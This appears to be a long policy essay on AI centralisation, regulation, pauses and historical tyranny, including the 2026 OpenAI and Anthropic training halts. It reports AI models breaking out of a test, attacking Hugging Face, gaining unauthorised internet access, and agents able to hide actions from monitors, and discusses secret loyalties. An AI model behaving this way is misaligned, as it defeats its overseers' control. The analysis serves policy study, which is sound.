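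Hadshar and Davidson's main concern about a single project is power. Rival developers have experts who can recognise malpractice in one another's systems, and a commercial reason to expose it. With only one project, very few outsiders would have that skill, so its leaders could more easily give their AI systems secret loyalties, which are hidden biases that make a system serve a small group while it appears to serve everyone. Competition may sometimes make this easier too, because a chief executive in a close race has an excuse for skipping checks, but Hadshar and Davidson think the loss of independent experts matters more.

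The public would probably also get less use out of AI. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good systems soon and at a reasonable price, whereas a monopolist can keep its best system for itself. Finally, the project would be closer to the government. A president has time to work closely with one company, but not with five at once. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and neither would be much of a check on the other.

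The case for a single project rests largely on racing and security. Companies that fear being overtaken may neglect safety, and a single project would have no rivals at home. Hadshar and Davidson doubt the gain would be large. Regulation could also slow several companies down, and teams inside one project might still compete. Rivalry sometimes improves safety too, because companies look for faults in one another's systems and want to appear more responsible.

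Pooling American chips in one project could either ease or intensify the race with China. The project might move faster and gain a longer lead, which would give it time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the American model or even blockading Taiwan. A large bureaucracy might also be slow and produce fewer new ideas. And politicians who had justified the project as a race against China would find it hard to explain why it should pause.

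The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. The government could instead protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves.

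Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it is "probably net bad", because the extra concentration of power outweighs the doubtful benefits. They say they could be wrong if it is impossible to secure more than one project, if regulation fails to slow the race between companies, or if China lacks the chips to respond. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% would care much more about reducing racing, and might reasonably reach the opposite conclusion from the same analysis.

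Their note gives little space to another argument for having fewer projects. If any developer might build a system that escapes, each additional developer makes an escape more likely, even if nobody is racing. But having more developers also makes it more likely that somebody finds a reliable method of alignment, which the others could then copy. More developers are an advantage only if that method would spread in time and protect people from systems built by careless developers.

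Hadshar and Davidson were not convinced by the argument that a single project is coming anyway because training runs will become too expensive for more than one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can share the market and both make a profit. A government that wants influence over AI for national security can also get it through contracts with several companies, as it does with weapons. Hadshar and Davidson thought that how well a project is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several, but they had not seen a design that would reliably stop a single project from ignoring its safeguards once it became powerful.

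### What a privacy law did to its market

The United States has never licensed frontier AI, so nobody can measure how many developers would survive if it did. There is evidence on a milder question, which is whether the cost of obeying a law drives business towards large companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018 and made handling personal data more expensive and legally riskier. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) gives two reasons why such a law might hurt competition. Large firms have more resources for compliance, and customers may prefer large suppliers because their products are better.

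The researchers recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used to sell advertising, host content and measure their audiences, before and after enforcement began. The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports that within a week the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the European Union. The average site went from 14.4 suppliers to 12.4, and advertising suppliers had the largest drop, at 24%.

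The websites were more likely to keep the leading suppliers, so concentration rose by 17%. The researchers measured concentration by squaring each supplier's market share and adding up the squares. Ten firms with 10% each would score 1,000, and a 17% rise would bring the score to 1,170, about the same as a market of eight or nine equal firms. The suppliers that gained share included those owned by Facebook and Google. In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson and colleagues attribute the rise to the websites' choice of suppliers rather than to whether visitors agreed to share their data.

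Johnson and colleagues found that the changes in supplier use and concentration had faded overall by the end of 2018, but persisted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. The sudden drop in the week of enforcement is hard to explain by anything but the law, but many other things could have contributed to the recovery over the following months.

The GDPR is an imperfect guide to AI laws. It applied to small firms as well as large ones, but a law on frontier AI can exempt small firms, so the study's results overstate how much reporting and audit rules would concentrate the market. They probably understate the effect of licensing, because a licensing agency can refuse to let a company in, whereas any supplier that complied with the GDPR could stay in business. The lasting effect in advertising also suggests that a law concentrates a market more when regulators enforce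 it more strictly, and they would enforce a law on frontier AI very strictly if they believed that the technology could kill people.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. It can happen without bribery, because companies know more about their products than officials do. Officials therefore ask them for advice, and large companies can afford to keep giving it. Howard quotes Marietje Schaake, a policy director at Stanford University, who imagines the head of JPMorgan telling Congress that finance is too complex for lawmakers and that banks should write their own rules on money laundering. She thinks Congress would laugh at him, but listens when AI executives make a similar argument.

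A captured law could be strict in ways that keep competitors out, or so lenient that large companies can do what they like. The American state laws of 2026 are a useful test for capture because large developers openly supported several of them.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028, these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for an independent audit every year. Serious incidents must be reported to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in imminent danger. The state cannot stop a company from training or releasing a model.

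The bill that became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives smaller developers of frontier models lighter duties than large ones. Smaller developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and not punish whistleblowers. The main penalty clause names only large developers, who also pay the state's costs of administering the law. A start-up that wanted to compete with OpenAI would face few new expenses until it had become a very large business. A company using the law to keep start-ups out would want them to face high expenses while they were still small.

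The number of regulated models will grow, though. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful now. The revenue limit should still protect small companies, as long as legislators adjust it for inflation and do not lower it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which passed the House unanimously and the Senate by 52 votes to 5. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that lawmakers wanted a de facto national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". Large developers have an obvious reason to prefer similar laws in several states to fifty different ones. But TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements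 about safety without national standards.

There is better reason to suspect that the law is too lenient. An auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan. But a company could follow its plan and still release something dangerous, as Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, points out in a Capitol News Illinois story that WTOP News republished. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, $3 million is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue. The company also chooses and pays its auditor. The bill bars each from having a financial stake in the other and bans payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient.

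A second Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have given developers much more protection from liability. Under the bill, which OpenAI supported, a developer would not have been liable for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have had to publish a safety plan, but Munis (2026) explains in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the bill had no way to enforce the plan. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped to draft liability bills in other states, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Experts told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass.

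Anthropic publicly opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported a different bill that would have made developers publish safety plans and held them liable for certain harms to children. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and may have had commercial motives, but legislators still heard an informed objection from inside the industry. That objection is a small example of what Hadshar and Davidson fear would be lost under a single project, which would have no such competitor.

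California's two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate auditors of AI companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them on 9 September. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that the industry cannot be left to "grade its own homework". From 2029, anyone auditing an AI company's compliance with California law must register with the state, and may not check their own earlier work or have interests that would compromise their judgement. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors who can show expertise in AI risks.

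Despite that aim, neither law requires developers to have an audit. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, if somebody sues over harm that a model caused, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company that can afford a good audit may therefore have a somewhat better defence in court. This advantage for large developers is mild, and far weaker than the immunity in SB 3444.

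OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian system of standards, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The industry was again divided, so its support or opposition is weak evidence of whom a law favours. It is more useful to look at who pays, who may enter the market and who decides what counts as safe. The laws in Illinois and California treat small developers fairly well on payment and market entry, but they leave much of the decision about what counts as safe to large developers.

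So far, capture in these states has meant weak rules, not closed markets, which should worry people who fear loss of control more than people who fear tyranny. People who fear tyranny would have more reason to worry if a state gained the power to stop a model. Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered state officials to seek expert advice on placing auditors inside frontier companies and on a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government would verify. A company with influence over an agency that only receives reports can avoid some embarrassment, but if the agency could also shut down models, the same influence might be enough to get a competitor's model shut down.

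## How restriction could make AI less safe

Some opponents argue that restricting AI would increase the danger it poses to people. Someone who trusted the government completely could still accept this argument. It is also relevant to the argument about tyranny, because a government whose rules are failing may ask for wider powers instead of repealing the rules.

Most of these arguments came up in a debate that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted in September 2023, which Scott Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The participants all thought AI was dangerous. None of them would defend the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had requested in a letter that spring, although many had signed it. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the fullest case against a pause in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire". Belrose assessed the pause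 that governments would probably adopt, rather than an ideal one. Belrose expected it to cover only some countries, leave chip development unrestricted and perhaps end abruptly.

### Work that moves elsewhere

If one country stops AI training, developers can train in another. Belrose expected that illegal laboratories in the restricting country would use computers abroad, the researchers least worried about safety would join foreign laboratories, and foreign governments would court the investment. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht applies this argument to the data-centre moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed. Leicht expects chips, money and talent to move out of the United States, and quite possibly to countries that aren't democracies, because the industry would have learnt that democratic voters can restrict it.

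A country that halts AI development also loses some of its lead. Alexander points out that if the West were two years ahead of China, it could stop for just under two years and still be ahead when it resumed. But the real lead is shorter. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, they would be at least a year ahead after a two-year American halt.

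Rival countries might not keep advancing, because catching up is easier than leading. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further. The restricting country can also withhold chips. Leicht acknowledges that liberal democracies control most of the supply chain for frontier AI, but answers that supply chains can move and that someone could gather the chips already abroad in one place. Export controls would therefore delay rivals, probably for long enough to allow a halt of some months but not one of ten years.

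Work can also shift between companies in the same country. A voluntary pause hurts the companies that care most about safety, because they are the most likely to follow it. A binding law solves that problem within the country, since careless companies have to stop too.

### Chips that pile up

Chip factories would keep running during a pause in training, so developers could use all the accumulated computing power once the pause ended. Researchers call this accumulated power a compute overhang. AI would then advance in one jump, though no further than it would have without the pause. Belrose thinks almost all the danger from misaligned AI comes from such jumps. When progress is gradual, developers can find faults in each model before they build the next, and can use well-tested models to help check slightly better ones.

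If the computing power behind the largest training runs would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, and developers kept buying chips as fast as before during a two-year halt, their first run afterward could be 25 times as large as the last one before it. Belrose estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, or grows about 1.7 times in two years. Most of the remaining fourteenfold growth would have to come from higher spending, and investors may not want to pay for chips that developers aren't allowed to train on. Companies would still buy some chips to run their existing models, though, and could switch them to training when the pause ended. The jump would probably be between 1.7-fold and 25-fold, and anything below fivefold would be smaller than an ordinary year's growth.

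Better algorithms would make the jump larger. If research continued and the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, two years of progress would make the new hardware nine times as effective. Existing models would also improve during the pause, because cheaper computing would let them try more answers and check their own work.

One remedy is to lift the pause in stages. If the legal limit tripled every six months, developers would need about a year and a half to make a 25-fold increase. Belrose doubts that politicians would keep to such a schedule, since pressure to lift the limit all at once would grow as foreign developers caught up. Governments could also stop the chips from accumulating. Belrose fairly complained in 2023 that most proposals ignored hardware, but MIRI's draft treaty would allow a cap on chip production, and the data-centre moratorium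 would leave fewer places to install new chips. These measures would also restrict other work that uses the same chips.

### Alignment research without new models

Alignment researchers learn by trying a method on a model, seeing where it fails and correcting it. A pause would confine them to the models they already have. Belrose argues that something similar happened before 2020, when researchers had no system that resembled a general intelligence. They worked from theory, and Belrose thinks most of the results were useless or misleading. Another participant, Daniel Filan, objected that the theorists had got some things right and had roughly described the direction alignment research later took.

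The loss also depends on when the pause begins. Belrose was writing about a pause that would have left researchers with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Models in 2026 can do far more, so a pause now would leave researchers much more to study. Alexander describes a "surgical" pause, in which developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, when the available models are most informative. Nobody knows when that point will come, so supporters of this approach advise stopping early.

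Belrose also thought alignment was going well, which made a pause less necessary. Researchers can read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a human brain, and Belrose expected training to remove any secret plan to harm people before it could matter. Critics replied that a model might behave well only because it had learnt to please the people in charge of it. Since then, OpenAI's models have broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. This makes Belrose's optimism harder to share, though it doesn't prove that the models have hidden goals. It also gives researchers plenty to work on during a pause.

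### Work in secret

People who keep developing AI despite a ban have a reason to hide their work. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to be less careful than legal ones, and outsiders would have little chance of catching their mistakes. But a hidden laboratory has to work with few chips, so secret work is a serious objection to a ban only once a small cluster can train a dangerous model.

Legal secrecy may be the more immediate problem. A law might restrict the release of new models but leave companies free to build and use them internally, and Leicht fears this is the kind of law Congress would pass. Outside researchers would then know least about the most capable systems. Even without such a law, companies are already considering keeping future frontier models inside their laboratories. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report that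 OpenAI and Anthropic employees think some new models may never reach the public.

The obvious remedy is to put independent evaluators inside the companies. Both have promised to do this and to give the evaluators full employee-like access, but according to Zvi, they have not fully provided that access, partly to protect their intellectual property. A law could require full access.

### How politics changes the rules

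Legislators seldom pass a rule in the form its designers wanted, and other people then use it for their own ends. Since 1970, for example, American federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Opponents can sue if they consider a study inadequate, which in practice gives a lot of power to whoever is organised enough to go to court. Opponents have sued to stop projects that would have reduced pollution, including Cape Wind, a wind farm planned off Massachusetts, and the Purple Line, a light railway in Maryland.

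Alexander draws a more reassuring lesson from other American regulators, which in his view usually err by blocking too much. The Food and Drug Administration delays good medicines but lets few dangerous ones through. San Francisco approves almost no housing of any kind, including bad housing. He also claims that the country has had no major nuclear accident since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975, but this overlooks the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Still, if AI regulators were as restrictive as these, progress would slow drastically or stop, and people who think AI could destroy the world might accept that.

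A regulator can be obstructive and still miss the main danger. Leicht expects this of any pause Congress might pass. It would need the votes of people who worry about jobs, the environment or the wealth of technology companies, and these groups have bigger lobbies than the people who worry about catastrophe, so safety campaigners would lose most of the arguments over the details. The data-centre moratorium fits his description fairly well, since it would please people who dislike new data centres while companies kept training in existing ones. The later bill by Sanders and Casar does not, because it aims at superintelligence itself.

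Leicht also thinks that campaigning for a moratorium wastes political support for AI safety. An idea that appeals to the left of one party and the populist right of the other rarely gets 60 votes in the Senate, and moderates can show they are not against technology by condemning it. Moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the premise of the data-centre bill within hours. Radicals sometimes help moderates by making a milder version look reasonable, but Leicht saw nobody offering a milder version of the bill. He would start with reporting rules and protection for whistleblowers, then build up independent auditing, and only then write narrow rules for the problems auditors find.

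Later events count partly against Leicht. Amodei's compulsory waiting period and the limits on superintelligence that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* both resemble a halt but are milder. The summer's incidents probably did more than Sanders to prompt these proposals, but his bill evidently did not prevent them. Leicht was right that the moratorium itself would struggle in Congress.

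### One country or all of them

These objections apply much more strongly to a unilateral halt than to an international one. If every country with advanced chips joined and inspectors could verify that they had stopped, developers would have almost nowhere to move, secret work would be harder, and no rival could use the time to catch up. But stocks of chips would still grow unless the treaty limited them, and alignment researchers might wait longer for new models, since countries that no longer feared being overtaken could maintain the halt for many years.

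A very long halt could also make people less safe, because AI might help them survive other dangers. Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. He thinks that without AI, there is a better than even chance that within 100 years humanity will either be in steep decline or have died out, most likely from engineered diseases. These are one person's guesses. They count against a permanent ban, though he does not think they count against short, well-designed pauses.

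Participants in the 2023 debate disagreed about whether an international halt was possible. Belrose thought it highly unlikely, and feared that the institutions needed to enforce one would make permanent global tyranny more likely. David Manheim, who wanted a pause until governments had set up a regulator, pointed to successful bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. He later conceded that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued. Alexander considers it "silly" to worry about world dictatorship, because such treaties usually fail when countries refuse to sign or comply, and voters would turn against a ban once it affected their laptops. If he is right, a treaty is less likely to produce tyranny, but also less likely to stop dangerous AI.

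Leicht worries most that Congress could pass a national moratorium long before diplomats finished a treaty, since politicians facing an election would want to claim a victory at once. The United States would then halt alone, which he considers worse than not halting at all. A single country that stayed out of the treaty could also become a haven for developers. Congress could reduce this risk with a law that took effect only once China and other named countries had joined.

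Others want the United States to stop first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead allows. He therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. The plan gives up part of the American lead for a better chance of a deal. It works only if the government can start and end a pause when its strategy requires.

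Amodei rejects a pause because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead, thinks AI's benefits are great, and believes that developers can build it safely. Only the first reason loses its force if China stops too. Zvi would like him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, which would show how much of his opposition depends on China.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

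OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI's first halt followed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Engineers used the time to secure the research environments, test them with attacks and expand monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned runs were still on hold when OpenAI announced the halt on 18 August, while smaller runs and product work continued.

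The second halt began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the halt, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environments. They found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's set-up, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw, in a widely used compression tool called Brotli, could have let attackers run code on other people's systems. OpenAI repaired what the agents found and cut its research models off from the internet. It has since built a system that can stop any research run within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила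 систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

Outsiders have confirmed only some of this. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

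Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, began moving more than 100 others, and dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

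*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original schedule. It still argues that Anthropic postponed something, because the company's October share prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic kept selling new products in the meantime and released two models on 9 November.

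It is hard to tell whether rivals gained. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last of them leads a ranking of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker. But Google must have begun work on the first of these models before OpenAI's September halt, so the releases are weak evidence that it gained from the halt. OpenAI says the halt had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit, but the company released two new models on 17 November. Losing six weeks could hurt Anthropic more, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of his essay, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

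The halts were too short to test most of the objections to a pause. At fivefold annual growth, the computing power available for training would rise by about 5% in 11 days and 20% in six weeks, too little for a dangerous jump. Few researchers would move abroad over such a short delay.

Safety researchers can still learn during a halt in training, as OpenAI did when it found many weaknesses while its training was stopped. But it relied on its strongest models to find them, according to *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A law against running such models would have prevented that work, whereas a law against training larger ones would not.

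The companies also chose when to stop, what to exempt and when they had done enough. A government would have to write those choices into law and enforce them against companies that wanted to continue, but it could stop all the developers in its territory at once. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI complains of making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and wants common standards so that careful companies do not lose out. A binding rule could set such standards for American companies better than voluntary halts can.

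OpenAI's halts are no guide to how long a government pause would last, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to resume quickly. A regulator earns nothing when training restarts and takes much of the blame if something then goes wrong, so it has good reason to wait.

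## What centralised power has done in the past

The argument that restricting AI could lead to tyranny relies heavily on historical examples. Hitler, Stalin and Mao each ruled a highly centralised state, and together they caused tens of millions of deaths. But modern France is also highly centralised, and it is not a tyranny. Whether the examples apply to AI depends on which features of those governments led to these deaths, and whether a government that restricted AI would acquire those features.

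### Rummel's count

R. J. Rummel, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, spent much of his career counting the people governments had murdered. He called such killing democide. The term covers the deliberate killing of unarmed people, and also deaths that a government causes through recklessness so extreme that it amounts to intent, such as deaths from overwork in labour camps. It includes civilians killed in the indiscriminate bombing of cities, but not soldiers killed in battle.

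*Death by Government* (Rummel, 1994) estimates that governments killed almost 170 million people in this way between 1900 and 1987, about five times as many as died in battle. Totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly every part of life in the service of an ideology, account for nearly 138 million of these deaths. Authoritarian regimes, which monopolise political power but control less of private life, account for most of the rest. Democracies account for about 1%, mostly foreign civilians killed in wartime bombing. By Rummel's count, the Soviet Union killed 62 million people, Communist China 35 million, Nazi Germany 21 million and Nationalist China 10 million.

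Rummel worked from published estimates rather than archives. He collected more than 8,100 of them from over a thousand sources, added up the lowest and highest figures for each regime, and chose a total in between that he considered cautious. His highest total is near 360 million. This method works well only if the sources err about equally in both directions. For secretive regimes they often err upwards, because many of the estimates come from refugees and political enemies and nobody can check them. Tomislav Dulić examined the Yugoslav figures in 2004 and found that Rummel had relied on poor sources and that his totals were too high.

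Later research has undermined Rummel's Soviet figure more than his others. He attributes almost 40 million deaths to the Gulag, the Soviet system of labour camps. Anne Applebaum's *Gulag* (2003), which draws on archives opened after the Soviet collapse, estimates that about 18 million people passed through the camps between 1929 and 1953, and most of them survived. Rummel's figure covers a longer period, but Stalin's years were by far the deadliest. The historian Timothy Snyder estimated in 2011 that Stalin's government deliberately killed about 6 million civilians, or 9 million including foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps.

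Estimates of how many people governments have killed depend as much on definitions as on sources. Rummel at first left out the famine of China's Great Leap Forward because he did not think Mao had intended it. He later changed his mind and added 38 million deaths for China, along with 50 million for colonies. This raised his total for the century from 174 million to 262 million, according to a statement that the website Justice for North Caucasus reposted.

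The ranking of regimes is much more reliable than the totals. Rummel's lowest figure for totalitarian regimes is higher than his highest for authoritarian ones, and his lowest for authoritarian regimes is higher than his highest for democracies. If Snyder's 9 million replaced Rummel's whole Soviet figure, totalitarian regimes would still have killed about 85 million people, around fifty times as many as democracies.

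The colonial deaths complicate this pattern more than the Soviet ones do. Britain, France and Belgium had elected parliaments while they ruled colonies whose people could not vote them out. Voters may stop a government from mistreating them but leave it almost free to mistreat others. Rummel also points out that when democracies killed foreigners in large numbers, officials generally hid the killing. That is a reason to worry about any part of an AI restriction that works in secret, even in a country with fair elections.

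Unchecked power does not always lead to mass killing. Rummel, in *Democide Through the Years*, finds that 29 totalitarian regimes, out of a sample of 214, did the great majority of the killing. Yet after the Second World War the population living under such regimes rose sharply and stayed high for about thirty years, while the killing declined. Rummel thinks new rulers kill most while they are remaking society and destroying the old elite, and that killing later falls because the founders die and their successors are less fanatical. War also has a large effect. Yearly democide correlates fairly closely with yearly war deaths (0.66), but only weakly with the population under totalitarian rule (0.25).

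Rummel's sample of 214 regimes can't show how often a given type of government commits democide, or murder by government. *Statistics of Democide* explains that 141 of the regimes had committed it, and that Rummel picked the other 73 to represent a range of cultures and political systems.

### The famine of the Great Leap Forward

Unchecked rulers can also kill millions without meaning to. In 1958 the Chinese Communist Party launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country within a few years. By then the Party controlled all production and distribution of food. Peasants had no wages or land of their own, could not legally store grain, and ate in communal kitchens. They could not leave for somewhere with more food.

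*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths from the famine. The low figure comes from the demographer Ansley Coale and the high one from the historian Frank Dikötter. Judith Banister estimated 30 million.

The first step towards the famine was false information. Local officials could hope for promotion if they reported spectacular harvests, and risked accusations of disloyalty if they reported ordinary ones. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but the real figure was about 200 million. Newspapers belonged to the party and printed the good news. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a private letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and began a purge of people with similar views, so other officials learnt that they could be punished for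 reporting bad news. That autumn the harvest per person fell by about 15%, and the state took a larger share than the year before.

The countryside as a whole had enough to eat. Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state had taken its grain in 1959, rural areas kept an average of 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimate that people needed about 804 to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy labour. Mass death was therefore possible only if food was distributed very unequally, and more people died in the regions that grew more food.

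The explanation is that planners fixed each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose they expected 100 units of grain per person from a fertile district and 60 from a poor one, and meant to leave 50 in each. The quotas would be 50 and 10. If both harvests fell short by a fifth, the fertile district would grow 80 and keep 30, while the poor one would grow 48 and keep 38, so the district that grew more would have less to eat per person. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32–43% of the deaths, or between 5 and 19 million people. To avoid relying on the falsified harvest reports, they reconstructed production from weather, soil, land area and population.

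The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after the worst months. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain back to the villages and began importing food, using up 30 million tonnes of reserves in the process. At 804 calories a day, that much grain could keep about 370 million people alive for a year. It isn't clear how much of this grain was in store during the worst months, but even a third would have been enough for 120 million people.

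Afterwards the party blamed the weather and corrupt local officials. Mao lost some influence over economic policy, but he went on to launch the Cultural Revolution and remained party chairman until his death in 1976.

### Sen's claim about democracy and famine

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) and elsewhere that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Famines are cheap to prevent if a government acts early. In a democracy, a free press reports the first deaths, and ministers who ignore them expect to lose the next election. Sen mainly compared China with India, which has had no famine on the scale of China's since independence in 1947. The Bengal famine of 1943, which happened under British rule, killed 2 to 3 million people.

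Some cases appear to contradict Sen's claim that famines do not happen in functioning democracies. About a million people died in Ireland in the 1840s under an elected parliament and a lively press, though very few Irish people could vote. Indian politicians and scholars still dispute how many people died in Bihar in 1966–67. In Malawi in 2002, at least several hundred people starved under an elected government that had sold off its grain reserve. Niger's elected president played down a food crisis in 2005. Defenders of Sen answer that these were not functioning democracies, or that too few people died to count as a famine. Some of these answers are reasonable, but using them too freely makes the claim true by definition.

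The weaker claim that democracies rarely let very large numbers of people starve at once holds up well. Meng and colleagues note that over 60% of twentieth-century famine deaths occurred in economies without markets, such as China, the Soviet Union and North Korea, none of which had a free press or competitive elections. But poverty and war also cause famines, and most dictatorships avoid them most of the time. China has had no famine since 1961, although the Communist Party still rules.

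Democracy is also much better at preventing a disaster than at preventing a steady loss of life. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths exceeded the toll of the whole Chinese famine every eight years or so. Deaths from poor health care, spread over years, get less news coverage than a famine. If AI did harm gradually, voters and journalists might overlook it in the same way.

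The famine shows what goes wrong without checks on power. Chinese people could not remove Mao when his policy failed. His subordinates hid the failure from him, and no court, newspaper or opposition party could expose it. No province had the legal right to refuse the quotas. According to Rummel, churches, unions, companies, agencies and parties in a democracy pull their members in different directions, so leaders find it hard to unite enough people behind a murderous policy, and somebody usually leaks the plan.

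Suppressing information endangers AI safety as well as liberty. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan observes that people under totalitarian rule avoid reporting coming disasters because doing so looks disloyal. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A state AI monopoly whose engineers were afraid to report alarming results would struggle to avoid losing control of its AI. Caplan grants that such regimes can be very effective once they take a danger seriously, as when Stalin built nuclear weapons very quickly.

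### How tyrannies have ended

The best-known totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Nazi Germany fell after twelve years, and the Soviet Union after about seventy. A future regime could lock in its power only if it avoided whatever ended these, so it matters whether they fell for some unavoidable reason or because their rulers were unlucky. Caplan thinks it was mostly bad luck.

Germany is Caplan's clearest case. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and only military defeat removed the Nazis. Caplan thinks Hitler could have ruled for life, as Stalin and Mao did, if he had followed the more cautious foreign policy his generals wanted.

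The regimes of Stalin and Mao changed only when new leaders took over. Nikita Khrushchev kept the Soviet system but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms escaped his control, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping loosened control over daily life and turned towards markets within a few years of Mao's death. Caplan argues that these changes happened because the new leaders were unwilling to keep accepting the harm their systems caused, not because of economic failure, since both regimes were most secure when millions were starving.

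They lost their faith partly because senior officials travelled and knew that people elsewhere were richer and freer. A totalitarian regime can shield its future leaders from the outside world by cutting itself off, as North Korea has, but Caplan argues that it then misses new ideas and falls behind rivals that may eventually be strong enough to overthrow it.

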